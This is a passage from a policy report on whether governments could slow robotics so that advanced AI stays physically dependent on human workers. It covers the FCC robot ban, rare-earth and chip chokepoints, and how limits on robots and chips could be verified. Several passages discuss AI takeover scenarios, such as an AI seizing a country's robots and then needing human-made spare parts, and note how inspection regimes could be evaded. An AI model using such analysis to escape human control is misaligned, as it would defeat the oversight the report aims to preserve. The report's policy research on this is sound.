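The strictest American measure came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most electronic devices before companies can import or sell them. In June 2026 Lutnick told executives at a private meeting that his department was looking closely at subsidized Chinese robots, according to the Taiwanese site TechNews. On July 27 a group of security agencies convened by the White House determined that foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" posed an unacceptable risk. The next day the FCC added these devices to its Covered List of equipment that cannot receive new approvals, as it announced in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026).

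According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, the rule covers robots that move on the ground, can operate at a distance from a person, and weigh more than 4.4 pounds. They must also have a sensor, a network connection and control software. This includes humanoids, robot dogs, delivery robots and driverless warehouse carts. The rule does not cover robot arms fixed to a factory floor. It also leaves out drones, cars and medical devices, some of which have their own rules.

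The FCC's ban applies to robots from every foreign country, including allies. To count as American, a robot must be made in the United States, and American components must make up more than 65% of its total component cost, rising to 75% in 2029. The law waives the component test for commercial products sold off the shelf. Without that waiver, many American humanoids might fail, since Chinese suppliers make most of the key parts. A robot designed in California but assembled in Asia probably counts as foreign.

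Makers can ask the Pentagon for an exemption until January 2028, but they need a plan to move production to the United States, with money committed to it. Morrison Foerster's lawyers think a company that relies heavily on Chinese suppliers is very unlikely to get an exemption.

The FCC's ban on foreign-made mobile robots also has large gaps. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), companies can keep importing and selling already approved models, and owners can keep using theirs. The pressure on makers will therefore build slowly, as they want to change their designs, because even a minor hardware change may need a new approval. Chen (2026) reported in *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports* that Chinese makers were still working out what the ban would mean for their future products.

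In May 2025, well before the ban, the leaders of the House committee on China asked the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the FCC to investigate Unitree over possible links to the Chinese military. Later that year the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth setup of several Unitree robots that let an attacker take full control of one robot and use it to infect others nearby. The official fear that someone might "remotely commandeer the robots" is therefore more than a pretext for protecting American companies, though American robots could have similar flaws.

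Of these governments' measures, the FCC's rule comes closest to the limits that RAND's researchers suggested, because it targets mobile, connected machines and leaves out specialized robot arms. But it does almost nothing to address physical dependence. American companies can still build any number of humanoids, with hands as skillful as engineers can make them, and more companies will do so if the ban works as intended.

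The first waiver came in October 2026, when the FCC let a company change the hardware of a robot that already had approval, as the law firm Wiley reported in *Covered List Roundup*. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* identifies the company as the chipmaker Intel and the machines as factory robots. A chipmaker was therefore the first to get relief from a rule that might have slowed its automation, even though keeping people in chip plants is one of the main aims of narrow restraint.

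### Congress and a national strategy

The FCC rule does not affect purchases by the federal government. The American Security Robotics Act, a bipartisan bill from early 2026, would ban federal agencies from buying or operating humanoids and other unmanned ground vehicles made by foreign adversaries, and it is aimed at China in particular, according to the robotics site Robohub.

The National Commission on Robotics Act, also bipartisan, would create a commission to prepare for a national strategy. In June, Wang and Marsh (2026) argued for it in *America Needs a National Robotics Strategy*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favors faster innovation. Neither bill seems to have become law.

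Members of Congress have also formed a Robotics Caucus to educate their colleagues and develop a strategy. DLA Piper's *Congressional Robotics Caucus* (2025) lists international standards that reflect American values among the caucus's goals. Such standards could include safety limits, but the caucus presents them as part of keeping American leadership.

The executive branch has been slower. Robotics 24/7's *Trump administration eyes national robotics strategy in effort to compete with China* relayed a report that the administration was considering an executive order on robotics for 2026, but no order appears to have followed. The government's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, features an order on childhood cancer and another on advanced AI, but apparently none on robots.

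Outside groups have drafted what an order might contain. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Memorandum for President Trump on a National Robotics Strategy* calls for faster adoption across American industry and less reliance on China, and mentions "responsible use" as a goal. The House Science Committee (2026) cited the memo in its background paper for an April hearing on robotics.

For now, much of the promotion of American robotics comes from the Pentagon, whose 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, according to IEEE RAS's *Robotics Roadmaps from Around the World*. The article describes the United States as otherwise leaving robotics largely to private investors. The country has no national robotics plan comparable to China's because it tends to rely on markets, not because it has decided to hold robotics back.

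### South Korea, Japan and Europe

American allies have relied more on promoting robotics. South Korea already had more robots per factory worker than any other country when its industry ministry started the K-Humanoid Alliance in April 2025. About 40 companies, universities and research institutes joined. They plan to develop a shared AI "brain" for robots by 2028, along with a light humanoid that can lift 20 kilograms. The ministry expected more than 1 trillion won (about $700 million) of investment by 2030. An earlier government plan aimed to have a million robots working in the country by 2030.

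Japan's government uses "physical AI" to mean much the same thing as embodied AI. Its budget for the year from April 2026 set aside a total of about 387 billion yen ($2.5 billion) for Japanese AI models, data and physical AI. The industry ministry wants Japanese companies to have 30% of the world market for physical AI by 2040. Japan's workforce is shrinking, as China's is, so it would have a strong reason to buy robots even without a rival.

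European funding is smaller. The European Commission's Apply AI strategy, from October 2025, directs about €1 billion to the use of AI in a range of industries, of which robotics is only one. Germany's research ministry gave the Robotics Institute Germany, a network of universities and research centers, €20 million over four years. AgiBot alone earned more than ten times that amount in the first half of 2026. A budget of that size can pay to train researchers, but it will not close the gap with China in factories and suppliers.

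A joint limit would have to cover robot makers in Japan, South Korea and Germany, and all three countries are spending public money to increase their share of the market. Under an agreement, they would have to give up that growth. South Korea's targets run to 2030 and Japan's to 2040.

### No official proposal to slow robots for safety

None of these governments seems to have proposed slowing robotics because of the dangers of advanced AI. The nearest examples were efforts to protect jobs. In December 2024 Trump, then president-elect, backed American dockworkers who opposed automation. Their contract, which runs until 2030, forbids fully automated terminals at ports on the East and Gulf Coasts. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a tax on companies that replace workers with robots.

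The port contract keeps people at an essential link in the supply chain, which is what narrow restraint would require. It shows that American employers can operate under such a rule for years when a union is strong enough to demand it. But the dockworkers could threaten a strike that would stop much of the country's trade, and people worried about AI have no similar leverage over a chip plant.

Laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, affect robots only indirectly. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. These include a model evading its developer's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder or assault if a person did it. The law could therefore cover a model that killed many people through a robot, but it does not limit what robots can do. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation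 Act, proposed in Congress, would have the government test advanced models for loss of control. It also regulates models rather than robots, so a company whose model passed the test could put it into any number of humanoids.

From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to check certain safety components whose behavior changes through machine learning. The checks may delay some products, but the regulation doesn't limit how many workers an approved robot can replace.

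American officials could quickly restrict capable robots if they changed their minds. The FCC acted one day after the security agencies sent their determination, without needing a vote in Congress. The agencies could use the same list to keep out foreign robots with dexterous hands, including stationary robots. But they have never used it against a whole category of American-made products, and the limit would have to cover American-made robots too before it could keep AI dependent on people.

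## Supply-chain chokepoints as a means of restraint

A government that wanted fewer capable robots could restrict the supply of a part they need instead of regulating the robots themselves. This works best at a chokepoint, meaning a component, material or machine that few suppliers make and that is hard to replace. For example, China began requiring export licenses for rare-earth magnets in 2025 as a move in a trade dispute, and the requirement delayed production of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus.

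### What goes into a robot

A typical factory arm has about six joints, each with an electric motor and a reducer (gearbox). The arm is bolted to the floor, draws power from a cable and runs a program stored in a control cabinet. A humanoid has many more joints and must carry its own battery, sensors and computer. Optimus has 28 actuators (units that move a joint) in its body and another 50 in its latest hands, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. The consulting firm estimates actuators make up 40 to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, sensors 10 to 20%, and computing 10 to 15%.

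Many humanoid joints use a harmonic reducer, which is compact and has almost no play. Inside it, an oval disc turns within a thin steel cup that has teeth around the outside. The disc bends the cup so that its teeth mesh with those of a rigid outer ring at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each full turn of the disc moves the cup by two teeth, so the motor turns 100 times for every turn of the joint. The teeth must be extremely precise, and a new production line needs special tools and long testing before robot makers will trust its products.

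A planetary roller screw turns a motor's rotation into a straight push, for example to extend a leg. Threaded rollers around a central screw share the load. McKinsey considers a shortage of planetary roller screws even more likely than a shortage of harmonic reducers, because the screws have few makers, long delivery times and few alternatives.

| Part | What it does | Leading suppliers | Market share and trend |
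|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic reducer | Turns motor speed into force | Harmonic Drive Systems, Nabtesco, Leaderdrive | Japanese makers have led; Leaderdrive has 30 to 40% of China's market |
| Planetary roller screw | Turns rotation into a straight push | SKF and a few Asian companies | Few makers |
| Rare-earth magnet | Makes small motors powerful | Chinese companies | China made about 50% in 2005 and 94% in 2024 |
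| Encoders and precision bearings | Measure and support a joint's rotation | Many | China makes about 40% |
| Six-axis force sensor | Measures pushes and twists | ATI Industrial Automation, OnRobot | Few makers |
| Onboard AI computer | Runs the robot's AI model | Nvidia, with its Jetson boards | Most humanoid makers buy ready-made boards, mainly Jetson |

The magnet shares come from *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA). The figure for encoders and bearings comes from Robohorizon's *The Real Humanoid Robot War Is Fought in the Supply Chain* (2026), which attributes it to McKinsey.

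Japan's lead in reducers is shrinking, at least in China. TrendForce's *Promising Future for Humanoid Robots Spurs Growth in Reducer Industry* found that Japanese companies held most of the market for harmonic reducers. Leaderdrive, a Chinese company founded in 2011, now supplies AgiBot and UBTech, according to Humanoid.guide's *Leaderdrive harmonic reducers surge as humanoid demand lifts shares*. Demand for harmonic reducers in industrial robots grew from 878,000 in 2020 to 1.93 million in 2025, according to MarketPublishers' *Global Robotic Harmonic Drive Reducers Market Research Report 2026* (2026).

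Reducers and screws in turn depend on precision grinding machines, many of which come from Japan, Germany and Switzerland. The United States imports about half of its machine tools, so it would struggle to control this chokepoint without its allies.

A factory arm needs motors and reducers but usually no roller screws, battery or powerful AI computer. A limit on roller screws would therefore not affect most factory arms. A limit on magnets would affect both humanoids and factory arms, along with electric cars and wind turbines.

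### China's rare-earth controls

The strongest common magnets contain the rare earths neodymium and praseodymium. Makers often add a little dysprosium or terbium so the magnets keep their strength when hot.

In April 2025, China retaliated against President Trump's tariffs by requiring export licenses for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets containing them. Exports fell sharply for two months, and some carmakers outside China had to cut production or close plants temporarily, according to the IEA.

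Elon Musk told investors that month that the controls were delaying Optimus. He said most Tesla cars could do without these magnets, but the robot's arms needed small motors that would not overheat. McKenna (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says Tesla will have ‘thousands’ of Optimus robots* that China wanted assurances that the magnets had no military purpose, and that a Shanghai lawyer expected American buyers to wait at least six months for a license. Musk still predicted thousands of robots by the end of the year, but Tesla shipped a few hundred at most.

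The magnets were probably only part of the reason. China later granted licenses and exports recovered. Yet by September 2026 Tesla had raised production about tenfold but was still having trouble with its suppliers, its automated equipment and the robot's hands, according to The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*.

In October 2025, China added five more rare earths and some processing technology to the list and extended the rules to foreign-made products with as little as 0.1% Chinese rare-earth content, according to Global Rift's *Why the West Can't Quit China's Rare Earths* (2026). A German company could have needed Beijing's permission to sell a motor to an American one. The IEA estimated that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion of yearly production outside China at risk. In *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S.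 Defense Supply Chains* (2025), Baskaran thought the rules strengthened China's position before a meeting between Trump and Xi.

After that meeting, China suspended the October rules for a year, until November 10, 2026. The day before they were due to return, it extended the suspension by two months, to January 10, 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. The suspension never covered the April 2025 licenses, which are still required, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

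China has meanwhile treated some customers much worse than others. It exported a record quantity of magnets in the first half of 2026 but held back supplies to the United States and, from January, restricted Japan, according to Hsiao (2026), in *China's magnet exports hit record highs*. In July it banned exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to 14 European organizations, including the arms maker Rheinmetall and the Italian motor maker Lafert. The European Union had put 14 mainland Chinese and Hong Kong companies on a sanctions list the day before, and many people saw the ban as a response, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains* (2026).

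### American and allied controls on chips

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and together with the Netherlands and Japan it restricts sales of the machines that make them. These controls have had a large effect on computing. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The 81,000 figure is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye estimated the Huawei site's power supply from satellite images of its cooling equipment, then calculated how many chips it could run.

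*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's main shortage now is fast memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, by which time the weaker performance of Huawei's chips will increasingly hold it back.

This lead also depends on what Washington allows. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese developers have also smuggled chips and rented them in nearby countries. *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead* (Parekh, 2026) describes American efforts in November to stop both.

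Chip controls have slowed Chinese robotics much less. China installed a record number of industrial robots in 2025, and most of them don't need advanced AI. Humanoids do need it, but their onboard computers are far less powerful than a data center, and Chinese makers still use Nvidia's boards.

China also has enough computing power to train large robot models. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 81,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ operations, the training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in less than nine hours. Huawei's chips may be less efficient, but even at a quarter of this speed they would take about a day and a half. The chip controls could still delay the best general models, and so the "brains" that developers build from them.

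### What a humanoid costs without Chinese parts

The most specific estimate puts the parts for Tesla's second-generation Optimus at about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. Robohorizon attributes the figures to an analysis cited by McKinsey but does not name the analyst, so the assumptions are hard to check.

The increase looks high but possible. SemiAnalysis estimated that a robot arm costs 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China, and the same ratio would raise the cost of Optimus's parts to about $101,000. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* forecasts that by 2050 humanoids will cost $50,000 in rich countries and as little as $15,000 in poorer ones that use more Chinese suppliers. That gap is proportionally larger, but other differences between those markets may explain part of it.

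Tesla seems to be preparing to build Optimus with or without Chinese parts. *Tesla's Optimus Humanoid Robot Mass Production Nears* (Zafar, 2026) reports that Taiwanese companies are expected to supply it with harmonic reducers and joint modules. But *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Tesla has also been auditing suppliers in China. Musk wants Optimus to cost $20,000 to produce, and analysts told Luna Sun of the South China Morning Post that this might be impossible without Chinese parts.

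Losing Chinese suppliers would therefore delay cheap humanoids in the West, but the delay would matter less as the robots improved. Davidson and Hadshar's hypothetical humanoid does $240,000 of work a year, so it would earn back the cost of its parts in just over two months at $46,000 with Chinese suppliers, or six and a half months at $131,000 without them. Few buyers would refuse such a robot because it took four months longer to pay for itself. High prices therefore restrain robotics most while robots are still clumsy and there is the least safety reason to slow them.

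### Who could use each chokepoint

China controls the strongest chokepoint, magnets, and also has the most robots. It could withhold magnets to slow American, Japanese and European robot makers, but no other country could use them to slow China. Japan and Europe could stop selling China reducers, screws and grinding machines. That would hurt some Chinese companies for a time, but China already has about 50 to 70% of the expertise in manufacturing and in producing core components, according to a partner at the consultancy Bain quoted by Tom's Hardware. The United States could withhold Jetson boards, but that would probably speed up a switch to Chinese chips that is already under way.

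So no country alone can use these parts to slow robotics worldwide. If every country with a chokepoint used it against the others, China would probably lose the least, and its share of the world's robots would grow.

### How soon substitutes would appear

Magnets would take longest to replace. Even with planned expansions, existing plants will meet well under 20% of magnet demand outside China in 2035 without Chinese supply, according to the IEA. New plants need equipment that few companies outside China sell, and some of it takes years to arrive. Refining is changing faster. China's share fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, and could reach 70% by 2035 if new projects open on time, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026).

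Buyers can also reduce their need for a restricted material. After China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, Japan worked with its industry to cut demand and eventually used 30% less. Musk announced in September 2026 that the motor in Tesla's self-driving Cybercab contained no rare earths. An industry official quoted in *Elon Musk says Tesla has a rare-earth-free motor. Should China be worried?* (2026) doubted that the motor could match ordinary ones. A robot's wrist also has much less room than a car for a bulkier motor.

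Stockpiles would cheaply reduce the impact of a short embargo. The IEA estimates that storing a year's supply of vulnerable magnet imports for all countries outside China would have a net operating cost of about $200 million.

Robot makers could replace harmonic reducers sooner by redesigning some joints around other gearboxes, which are often heavier or less precise. For onboard computers, Qualcomm already sells a processor for humanoids, and Tesla has adapted its own car chips.

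### Whether controls can target dangerous uses

A supplier cannot tell from a magnet whether it will end up in a hospital robot or in one that repairs a chip plant, so governments ask buyers how they plan to use it, as China did with Tesla. This has had some success with military buyers. In November 2026 China extended a suspension of its near-total ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States but kept the ban on sales to military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). A state can evidently keep a restriction on use while negotiating away a broader one.

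Robots are a harder case because their use can change after the sale. A company could buy a humanoid to guide museum visitors and later install software for maintaining transformers. Restricting the right parts would therefore work better than asking buyers how they plan to use the robot. Limits on roller screws and force sensors would mainly affect robots that can walk or handle objects carefully, which are the ones most able to replace repair crews.

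Export controls also limit only new robots. Those already at work would keep running until they needed spare parts. An AI that had seized a country's robots would eventually need new reducers and magnets, and if the plants that made these parts still required skilled people, the AI would depend on those people. A rule to keep people in those plants would preserve this physical dependence without restricting exports, although an AI with large stocks of spares could go years without new parts.

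### What trade controls do to trust

The United States and China have both used their chokepoints for advantage. American officials defend the chip controls as a way to stay ahead, and China has restricted rare earth exports in response to tariffs and sanctions. If Washington proposed limiting roller screws to keep AI under control, Beijing would have good reason to suspect another attempt to hold China back.

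In the assurance game described earlier, a state should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will do the same. A trade embargo that reduced the state's confidence from 85% to 75% would change its decision. Controls also weaken the chokepoint by giving all buyers a reason to find other suppliers. Governments committed $65 billion to critical minerals in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2023, according to the IEA.

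The truce between China and the United States is some evidence on the other side. They have traded one set of controls for another for fixed periods and renewed the bargain at least once. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry offered to keep helping European buyers get rare-earth licenses and asked Europe to help with licenses for Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026). Officials who distrust each other can still manage such exchanges. But each side gets something it wants to buy, whereas a joint limit on robots would require both to sell less.

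### Licensing one component jointly

No group of countries seems to run a joint licensing scheme for any robot part. Harmonic reducers would be a reasonable place to start, because Japan and China both make them and neither could run the scheme alone.

The members would first have to define the part by size, strength and precision. If they covered only harmonic reducers, robot makers would switch to other compact gearboxes, so the definition would need to include anything that could do the same job in a robot's arm or hand. Besides Japan and China, the scheme would need Germany, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, which either make such gearboxes or could soon start.

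Ordinary export controls don't cover domestic sales. A joint scheme would have to license these too, or Chinese robot makers could keep buying without limit from Leaderdrive, and Japanese ones from Harmonic Drive Systems. Each reducer factory would report its output and mark every reducer with a serial number, and buyers would state which robot each one was for. The members would agree on a yearly limit on reducers for humanoids, but would not limit those for ordinary factory arms.

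That exemption would be the weakest point. Suppose a humanoid needs 14 harmonic reducers. If buyers diverted 5% of the 1.93 million that industrial robots used in 2025, they could build about 6,900 humanoids, roughly half of the lower estimate of world shipments that year. Inspectors would have to track reducers into the finished robots. Members would also need to declare their stocks before the scheme began, since reducers are small and keep well in storage.

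The members would also have to decide who could refuse a license. If any member could block any sale, members would soon use the scheme as another weapon in trade disputes. A safer rule would be to approve every sale within the yearly total unless the buyer had broken the rules before. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which China joined in 2004, is a looser model. Its members agree on common guidelines for nuclear exports, but each government issues its own licenses. A similar arrangement for reducers would be easier to set up, but each government would be judging its own robot makers.

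Reducer manufacturers might object less strongly than robot makers. A cap on supply would raise the price of reducers, so established companies could earn more from selling fewer. But the higher price would also attract new producers in countries outside the scheme, and Leaderdrive's rise suggests that a determined newcomer could become a serious competitor in little more than a decade.

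## Verifying limits on robots compared with limits on computing power

A joint limit on robots, or on the parts they need, would do little if its signatories could not detect cheating. In the assurance game described earlier, a state needs to be more than 80% sure that its rival will cooperate, and much of that confidence would have to come from inspections. Researchers have worked out in some detail how inspectors could check limits on AI chips, but nobody seems to have done the same for robots.

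### How inspectors would check AI chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Companies would declare which large groups of chips they own and what they run on them. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that the declared chips did no other large jobs, and that nobody had a large group of undeclared chips. A cheater would look for the weakest of these checks, so strong checks elsewhere would not make up for a weak one.

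If a company declared that it had trained a permitted model on 5,000 chips in March, inspectors could repeat random parts of the training on their own computers and compare the results. Power meters could show whether the chips had done more work than the company reported, and devices on the network cables could record samples of the data passing between the chips. The chips could digitally sign a record of each job.

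Baker and colleagues group these methods into six layers, each of which could in principle catch a violation if the others failed. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, network devices, and sensors such as power meters. The other three depend on people, namely whistleblowers, staff who are interviewed, and national intelligence agencies.

Most of the technical layers are not ready to use against a determined government. Security researchers have repeatedly broken the protections built into chips. A flaw in the hardware may be impossible to repair, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Whistleblower programs could start sooner. Secrets are harder to keep in large teams, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, but Baker and colleagues expect automation to shrink such teams. Ordinary inspections are already practical, according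 to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but they take a lot of labor and cannot monitor a site continuously.

### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect an agreement to fail first in the search for undeclared chips. New chips are easier to control because TSMC makes almost all the advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a few plants could register each chip and follow it to a data center. They could then inspect random samples on site, or ask an owner at short notice to return particular chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates such requests as highly as on-site inspections, though no government makes them yet.

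Chips sold before the agreement would be harder to find. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think they could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million untraced.

Large data centers are easy to recognize because they need a lot of cooling. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and typically has cooling towers, which are very unusual on a building that size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. A site with 1,000 H100s needs only the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

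Sites too small for satellites to detect are a serious problem for the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Satellites reliably detect only sites with the power of about 10,000 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, 1,000 H100s would reach the treaty's training limit in about 29 days, and a container of 100 would reach it in less than ten months. The treaty would therefore depend mainly on tracing chips and on whistleblowers.

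### How robots compare

| | Advanced AI chips | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | One company makes almost all the advanced logic chips | More than 150 humanoid makers in China alone, besides the makers of factory arms |
| Number needed to be useful | Thousands working together, to train a leading model | One |
| Typical site | Data center with heavy cooling | Almost any factory or warehouse |
| Power use | About 1 kilowatt per H100, including the equipment around it, day and night | Low and irregular |
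| Civilian users | Mostly large technology companies | Thousands of manufacturers, and a growing number of service companies |
| Effect of new software | The same chip can run a permitted or a forbidden job | The same body can do a permitted or a forbidden job, within its physical limits |

Baker and colleagues chose to track chips rather than electricity because electricity has many other uses. Tracking robots by their electricity use would be difficult for the same reason. Even if 700 robot arms drew an average of 1 kilowatt each, their 0.7 megawatts would be hard to detect in a car plant that also runs presses and paint ovens.

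China has begun to register its humanoids, which would give inspectors one advantage. In 2026, a committee under MIIT launched a system that gives each robot a permanent 29-character code. According to Xinhua, the accompanying standard requires makers to register every humanoid sold or used in China. A repair company must get permission to replace a key part, then relink the code and retest the robot. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* reports that the system also records joint wear and each robot's AI training history.

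By June 2026 the register covered more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies, equal to about three-quarters of the humanoids that Chinese makers had shipped since the start of 2025, by Counterpoint's count. Officials built it for product safety, so that they could tell whether a user or a maker was to blame for an accident. It leaves out ordinary factory arms, and a government would presumably not register robots it wanted to hide. Still, an agreement on humanoids could begin with a working register.

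### Hiding 5% of the robots

China had roughly 2 million industrial robots in 2024, so hiding 5% of them would mean hiding 100,000. The Beijing Municipal Government (2025) reports that Xiaomi's car plant uses more than 700 in its body shop, so 100,000 would equip about 140 such shops. KrASIA's *China's Xiaomi takes on Tesla, armed with 1,000 EV factory robots* gives a figure of 1,000 for the same plant, perhaps because it includes the other workshops. At that number, the hidden robots would equip 100 plants.

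Existing statistics would not reveal undeclared robots. The International Federation of Robotics assumes that robots are retired after 12 years, rather than counting those at work in each factory. If Chinese factories kept the robots they installed in 2016 for a 13th year, the figures would omit almost 100,000 working machines even if no one cheated.

Random inspections could work fairly well even if few factories hid robots. Suppose the hidden robots were in 143 of the 56,000 Chinese factories that have at least the basic "smart" grade. With 1,000 random visits a year, inspectors would have a 92% chance of visiting at least one of them. With 240 visits, the chance would be 46%. A cheater could instead put ten extra robots in each of 10,000 factories. Inspectors would then find some within a dozen visits or so, but ten unregistered robots in a large factory look more like a clerical error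 than a treaty violation.

Five percent of the world's advanced AI chips is about a million, roughly as many as Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced. By number alone, then, chips are no easier to account for than robots. But if each used as much power as an H100, a million chips working together would draw about a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor.

The researchers attribute 1.12 million of the chips to China. Hiding 5% of those would mean hiding 56,000 chips, which would need about 56 megawatts of power. A single site using that much power would be more than five times as large as the ones satellites reliably find. A cheater could divide the chips among 56 small sites, but training one large model across them would be slower and more people would know about it. Welding robots, by contrast, work just as well when they are hidden far apart.

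### When software changes what a machine can do

A software change can also make a robot forbidden without moving it. ICRAC, a group of experts who campaign for limits on military robots, wrote in a working paper that proving software has no autonomous mode is "virtually impossible" (ICRAC, 2018). It suggested tamper-proof records that could show afterward whether a person had controlled an attack. A Lawfare article similarly argues for requiring a responsible human to control each attack, because states could verify that rule.

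Records of this kind might work for repair robots. A power company could keep a log showing that a technician directed each job, and inspectors could check samples. But logs only record how people have used a robot, not what an AI could do with it after taking control, which is the concern behind physical dependence.

*AI Verification*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, addresses the more useful question of which functions an AI inside a system could command. A robot's body sets limits that software cannot remove. An arm fixed to a factory floor cannot climb a power pylon, however good its AI becomes. An agreement could therefore classify robots by mobility, reach, finger joints and ability to sense force. But such a rule would be very broad, covering even humanoids that only guide visitors.

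### What earlier agreements checked

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000. Governments told one another when they began a ship and how big it would be. The treaty provided for no inspectors, but battleships were hard to hide because they took years to build in a few well-known shipyards. Navies then turned to cruisers, because the treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number. A limit on humanoids might similarly lead makers to build robots with two skillful arms and wheels instead of legs.

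A 1987 treaty banned a class of Soviet and American missiles. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk was still allowed to make a longer-range missile whose first stage looked like that of a banned one. Up to 30 American inspectors therefore lived near the plant and checked every departing vehicle large enough to carry the banned missile. They later used an X-ray machine as well. The inspectors did not need to see the production lines, so the Soviet Union could keep its methods secret. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

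Inspectors could watch the gates of robot factories in the same way, but a harmonic reducer fits in a coat pocket, and a company can ship a humanoid in pieces. Assigning 30 inspectors to each of China's 150 humanoid makers would also require 4,500 people.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent because it covers civilian industry. Companies declare plants that make certain chemicals, and inspectors compare the equipment, records and sometimes samples with the declarations. Inspectors have typically visited about 240 of nearly 5,000 industrial sites a year, though they visit riskier plants more often. Any member can demand a sudden inspection of another country, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council vote against it within 12 hours. The accused country therefore cannot block the inspection alone, whereas it apparently could under the draft AI treaty.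 No member has demanded one, which suggests that governments are reluctant to accuse each other openly.

Some machine tools already have built-in limits on where they can be used. American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance* describes a detector that stops a Mazak machine from restarting after someone moves it, until the owner gets a new code from the manufacturer. DMG MORI fits all its machines with satellite positioning devices for a similar purpose. A relocation lock would suit factory arms, which are rarely relocated. A humanoid would need a lock that stopped it from leaving a permitted area. Neither lock would prevent an AI from giving a robot new work in its permitted location. Whoever controlled the codes could also shut down another country's factories.

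Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) concluded that the most durable inspection systems arose when rivals had "everything to lose from undetected cheating" and no other way to discover it. Satellites cannot count robots inside factories, so countries would need inspectors to detect cheating. But governments do not yet believe they could lose everything because of a rival's hidden robots.

### What an agreement could limit

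| Limit | How to check it | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of robots | Register, sales records and random visits | Unregistered robots in ordinary factories |
| Output of actuators | Monitoring at the gates of declared makers | Stockpiles and undeclared workshops |
| Unstaffed operation of named sites | Inspectors on site, payrolls and interviews | Employees with nothing essential to do |
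| Robots that build robots | Human working hours for each robot made | Moving automated steps to a supplier |

The total number of robots is the hardest figure to check. It is also the least useful measure of physical dependence, because it includes every welding arm. Actuators pass through fewer companies, but inspectors would still have to track them into finished robots.

Limits on robots are much easier to verify at named sites. There are few advanced chip plants, everyone knows where they are, and an agreement on AI chips would already send inspectors there. The difficulty is deciding what counts as proof. A company can prove that its plant runs without people by sending everyone home, but it cannot prove that the plant needs people, because it could deliberately let the machines stop. Inspectors would do better to look for equipment that could replace the staff. Baker and colleagues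 describe how nuclear inspectors visit sites during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes. Similar visits to a chip plant could confirm that the owner had not installed mobile repair robots.

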